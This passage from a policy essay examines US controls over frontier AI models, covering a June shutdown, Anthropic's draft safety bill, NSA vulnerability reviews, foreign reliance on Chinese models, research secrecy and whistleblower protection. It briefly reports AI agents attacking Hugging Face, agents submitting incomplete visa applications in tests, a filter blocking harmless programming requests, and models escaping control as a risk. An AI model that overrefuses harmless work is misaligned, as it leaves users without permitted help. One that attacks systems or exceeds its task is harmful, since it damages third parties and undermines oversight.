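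The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove retaliation. Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not, so the government could no longer ask Anthropic to wait. The government also lifted the controls after the company made a technical change, even though the Pentagon dispute continued. Without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the officials can show whether the company was treated as fairly as its rivals. De Mooy recommends written reasons and an appeal to a separate authority, which would protect honest officials as well as companies.

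Anthropic has since drafted a bill with a stricter safeguard and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could block a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Requiring a judge's approval would be a real check on political favours. But Anthropic would benefit from a high threshold, and by its own account of the Amazon report, the June shutdown would not have met it.

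Choosing who gets early access also concentrates power. De Mooy notes that about 100 organisations were on the approved list and that nobody has published the criteria for joining. A bank on the list can repair its software weeks before a bank that is not. RUSI adds that developers may grant the government access they would otherwise refuse, because being a trusted partner can help them win contracts.

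Another difficulty is that the NSA both decides which models have dangerous hacking abilities and breaks into foreign networks itself. A 30-day head start with such a model would help it either warn the makers of faulty software or keep the flaws secret and exploit them. No public evidence suggests that it has done the latter. Congress could require the agency to report in confidence how many serious flaws it found during reviews and how many it disclosed to the software makers. De Mooy would add a duty to notify an inspector general when officials fail to report, and an expiry date that returns the question to Congress if they keep failing.

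### Customers, allies and researchers

The June order cut off hospitals, universities and businesses that had done nothing wrong, along with a very large number of ordinary users. Even after the models returned, the new filter blocked more harmless programming requests than before. CyberScoop expected the filter to make Fable 5 harder to use for defence.

Foreign customers learned that Washington could switch off an American model overnight. RUSI expects allies to invest more in their own models and expects poorer countries to turn to Chinese models with public weights. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If many countries do the same, the United States will have less influence over how the world uses AI, and controls meant to hold China back will have pushed customers towards Chinese models.

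Arnold's highest tier would also restrict research. If methods for building models were state secrets, scientists could not publish them and foreign colleagues could not work on them. Published criteria and appeals would do little for these scientists, because a fair procedure can still exclude them. It would help more to narrow the rules, so that the state classified only the weights and a short list of the most valuable insights for a fixed period and left other research open. Since rivals rediscover many insights within months, letting a secrecy order expire after a year would give them little they didn't already have.

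### Telling the government more and the public less

To protect AI laboratories as strategic assets, officials would need test results to sort models into Arnold's tiers, the names of the people who work on a model to vet them, and access to data centres to improve their defences. Developers would therefore have to tell the government much more than California or New York now requires, and sooner. Neither state requires a report when a spy copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, although a government protecting a strategic asset would want to know about that theft before anything else.

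Federal policy has been moving in this direction. In June, Anthropic promised designated officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Jay Clayton, who leads the president's task force on AI, is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. The task force must make its recommendations by the beginning of February 2027.

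Executive Order 14409 leaves a large gap because its 30-day window depends on a planned release to partners. A developer that kept its best model for internal use might never have to consider the framework, yet that model may be the one spies most want. Strategic-asset status would have to begin when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, whether or not anyone plans to sell it. A proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover part of this gap by requiring companies to tell Washington how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

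Disclosing more to the government creates a new target for hackers. The Congressional Research Service warns that they may attack federal systems that hold sensitive details about many companies' models. Officials would reduce this risk by inspecting files on models and security plans at the company, without taking copies.

The public can reasonably know less about a strategic asset's defences, but this does not justify secrecy about how the company or its models behave. Outside researchers read the agents' transcripts and corrected OpenAI's explanation of the attack on Hugging Face. Under Arnold's highest tier, the research model behind the attack might have been a state secret. The researchers would then have needed clearances to read the transcripts, and perhaps permission to publish what they found.

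Employees could face prosecution as well as dismissal. OpenAI dismissed three researchers over how they handled sensitive information, though they dispute the company's account. If the government had classified information of that kind, prosecutors could charge an employee who shared it with an evaluator who lacked a clearance. Arnold does not explain how his scheme would protect whistleblowers. A law that created state secrets inside private laboratories would need to let staff take concerns to cleared members of Congress and inspectors general, and to forbid officials and companies from classifying an incident merely because it was embarrassing.
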